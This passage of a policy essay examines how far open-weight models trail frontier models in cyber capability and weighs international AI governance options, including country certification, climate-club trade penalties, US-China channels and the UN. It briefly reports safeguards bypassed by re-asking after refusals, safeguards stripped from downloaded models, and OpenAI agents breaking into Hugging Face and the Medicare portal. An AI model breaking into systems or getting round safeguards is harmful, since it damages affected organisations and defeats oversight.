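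Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the institute had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

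AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. One run in the simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's models. An attacker with a small budget could therefore try many more times with V4-Pro, though it did not get as far as Anthropic's models.

The newest estimate suggests a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capability. In joint testing by the British and American institutes, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

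All these figures are uncertain. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's general estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. Interconnects criticizes standard evaluations for using simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models with. The estimates are also based on release dates, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased models.

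President Trump claimed a longer lead in September, saying the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He may have meant unreleased models or chips, but none of the measurements of released models supports a lead of that size. A government writing rules would be safer assuming a lead of about six months.

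### What six months are worth

A short lag between the democracies' models and China's weakens rules against misuse. Suppose the democracies bar developers from giving the general public a model that can break into banks' computer systems. Six months later, a Chinese company releases a model that is just as good at it. Anyone can download that model, remove its safeguards and use it, and nobody can recall the copies.

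The delay is still useful if defenders get the restricted model first. If the model were ready in January and banks needed three months to find and fix the flaws it reveals, they would finish in April. A six-month lag would be long enough, since attackers wouldn't get an equivalent model until July. If the lag were only two months, attackers would have one in March, before the banks were done. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

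The rules should therefore not delay defenders as well. If banks could not use the model until a four-month compulsory test was over, they would start work in May and finish in August, a month after the attackers got their own model. Regulators could avoid this by giving trusted defenders supervised access during the test.

Six months would help much less against biological weapons, because countries can take years to develop a vaccine or build a factory for it. They could use the time to tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order, but an open-weight model that gave an amateur real help in making such weapons would remain dangerous long afterwards.

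The lag matters least for accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI. A duty to monitor agents during testing would make such accidents less likely as soon as it took effect, whatever Chinese developers did. Accidents could still happen at Chinese companies, but the rules would cover the most capable models, which are probably the hardest to control.

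A two-week test would use up less than a tenth of a six-month lead held by Western developers. A six-month pause could use up all of it, although Chinese developers learn partly from published American work, so they might slow down too. Democracies can therefore require serious testing without China, but a long halt would probably need China's agreement.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

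The democracies could also use trade to give outsiders a reason to join. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out how. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work like this:

1. A group of governments founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses developers.
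3. The organisation checks whether the country has the necessary law and can enforce it. If so, it issues a certificate.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods that depend on AI from countries without a certificate. They can also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them.

For example, the standards could require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current threshold. Data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips and companies that train large models would also need licences. The scheme would exclude military AI.

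Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If the American regulator finds that a country does not meet the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The UN agency imposes no penalties itself, but governments that want their airlines to fly to the United States have a strong reason to meet its standards.

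For AI, the pressure would come from exporters. A company that makes hospital scanners using an AI model from an uncertified country would lose its customers in every certified country, so it would either switch models or lobby for its supplier's government to join. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the scheme could begin with a few major players and grow in this way. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them, which would make joining cheaper.

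Under an optional rule in the design, a country must enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this rule a country that kept buying from outsiders would lose its certificate and face the same restrictions. Trager and colleagues accept that this strictness would make the agreement harder to start, and that if one key market left, others might follow.

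### The resemblance to climate clubs

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus had proposed something similar for climate change. A country benefits when others cut their emissions, even if it doesn't cut its own, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. The Niskanen Center describes his "climate club" as combining an agreed target price for carbon with a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the club.

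Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining the club would cost a country $10 billion a year and its own emissions cuts would bring it $2 billion in benefits. It would be $8 billion worse off inside the club, so it stays out. If the club's tariff costs outsiders $9 billion a year, staying out is more expensive than joining, so the country joins.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, used an economic model to study coalitions of countries that cut emissions. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions hardly cut emissions. Small trade penalties were enough to produce a large coalition that cut them substantially.

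The certification scheme relies on the same incentive, but three differences make it harder to run.

| | Climate club | Certification of AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What members restrict | All imports from outsiders | Goods that depend on uncertified AI, and perhaps exports of chips |
| What customs officers must know | Which country the goods came from | Which AI model contributed to the goods |
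| What happens if one large country stays out | Members' cuts still reduce warming | One unsafe open-weight model can spread to every member |

The G7 founded a climate club in December 2022 but left out the tariffs that made Nordhaus's version work. Governments could easily weaken an AI organisation in the same way, by keeping the certificates and dropping the penalties.

### Where certification could fail

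The scheme is weakest against models that people can copy freely. An import ban can stop physical goods such as scanners at the border, but not downloaded files. A company in a member country could fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model, rename it and sell it as its own. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. They propose licensing developers before they train a model, which works only if the developer's country has joined.

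Verification is difficult even for countries that join. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese or American laboratory might copy its secrets, so the proposal leaves inspections to each country's own regulator. That makes it easier for rivals to take part, but the other members would have to trust the Chinese regulator to report honestly on Chinese companies. The international organisation could check laws, budgets and staff, but it would find it much harder to discover a large training project that the government wanted to hide.

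China could also retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics, and by late November 2026 shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Members would need to decide in advance how much retaliation they could bear, and share the losses, or China could put pressure on the most exposed member until it left the group.

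Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. IELP Blog's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) notes that World Trade Organization judges have required discrimination between countries to be reasonably related to the policy's goal. Members could argue that a ban on scanners that use an untested model meets this requirement, but they would struggle to argue the same for a tariff on shoes.

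The offer to China would also have to improve. The United States already denies China the best AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few. Threatening to withhold chips therefore has little force. Promising to sell China better chips in return for certification would have more force, but Trager and colleagues expect that certification alone would probably not be enough to lift the export controls.

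The most immediate problem is the United States, which has no federal licensing of frontier models and would fail the proposed test. An EU-led group would have to restrict American AI before it dealt with China, and few of its members' businesses would tolerate that. The design could help a coalition that included the United States to expand, but it is not a practical way for other countries to start one without the United States.

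### The US–China channel

While the G7 discussed frontier AI, Trump and Xi created a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits at their Washington summit in September 2026. They also agreed to establish a separate channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would disclose. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and officials relied on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters reporting in VOA.

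Such a channel would be useful if an American company's agent escaped and entered a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent a crisis. But Washington might first have to hear from the developer, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The channel would be of little use during such a delay, so a G7 duty to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would make it more valuable.

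Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions". This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two descriptions differ, since the second would allow AI to act alone in minor operations. The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control.

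The military agreement complements a G7 regime because the G7's digital ministers do not deal with weapons. Trump's other remarks could be more awkward for his allies. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. A month earlier, his government had declined to join even a non-binding G7 statement.

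If the United States and China negotiated safety rules between themselves, these would cover most frontier developers, and the other G7 countries would have to accept rules they had not written. Such an agreement does not look imminent. A new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted that the race would continue. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

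### The United Nations

The UN includes almost every country, so it has standing that the G7 lacks. Its General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres invited outside experts, including those at frontier developers and safety institutes, to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The panel collects evidence and has no power to set rules, so it does not compete with a G7 regime. Governments that would distrust a risk assessment from seven rich countries might accept the same finding from the panel. Accepting it could later make it easier for them to adopt the G7's tests.

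Two days after the brief appeared, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the G7, the council can impose obligations on every UN member, though China and the United States can each veto them. In 2004 it used this power to require all countries to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could one day require every government to stop its developers from releasing models that help people build such weapons. The council would still need a way to identify those models, which the G7's testing institutes could help provide.

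Of these efforts, China's proposed organisation is the most likely to compete with a G7 regime, because it would set its own rules. A developer in Kenya or Indonesia might then have to choose between a Chinese test and a Western one. The G7 could make that less likely by publishing the tests that are safe to publish and accepting results from any laboratory that runs them properly, including one in Shanghai. Chinese developers could then meet the standard without their government joining a Western group.
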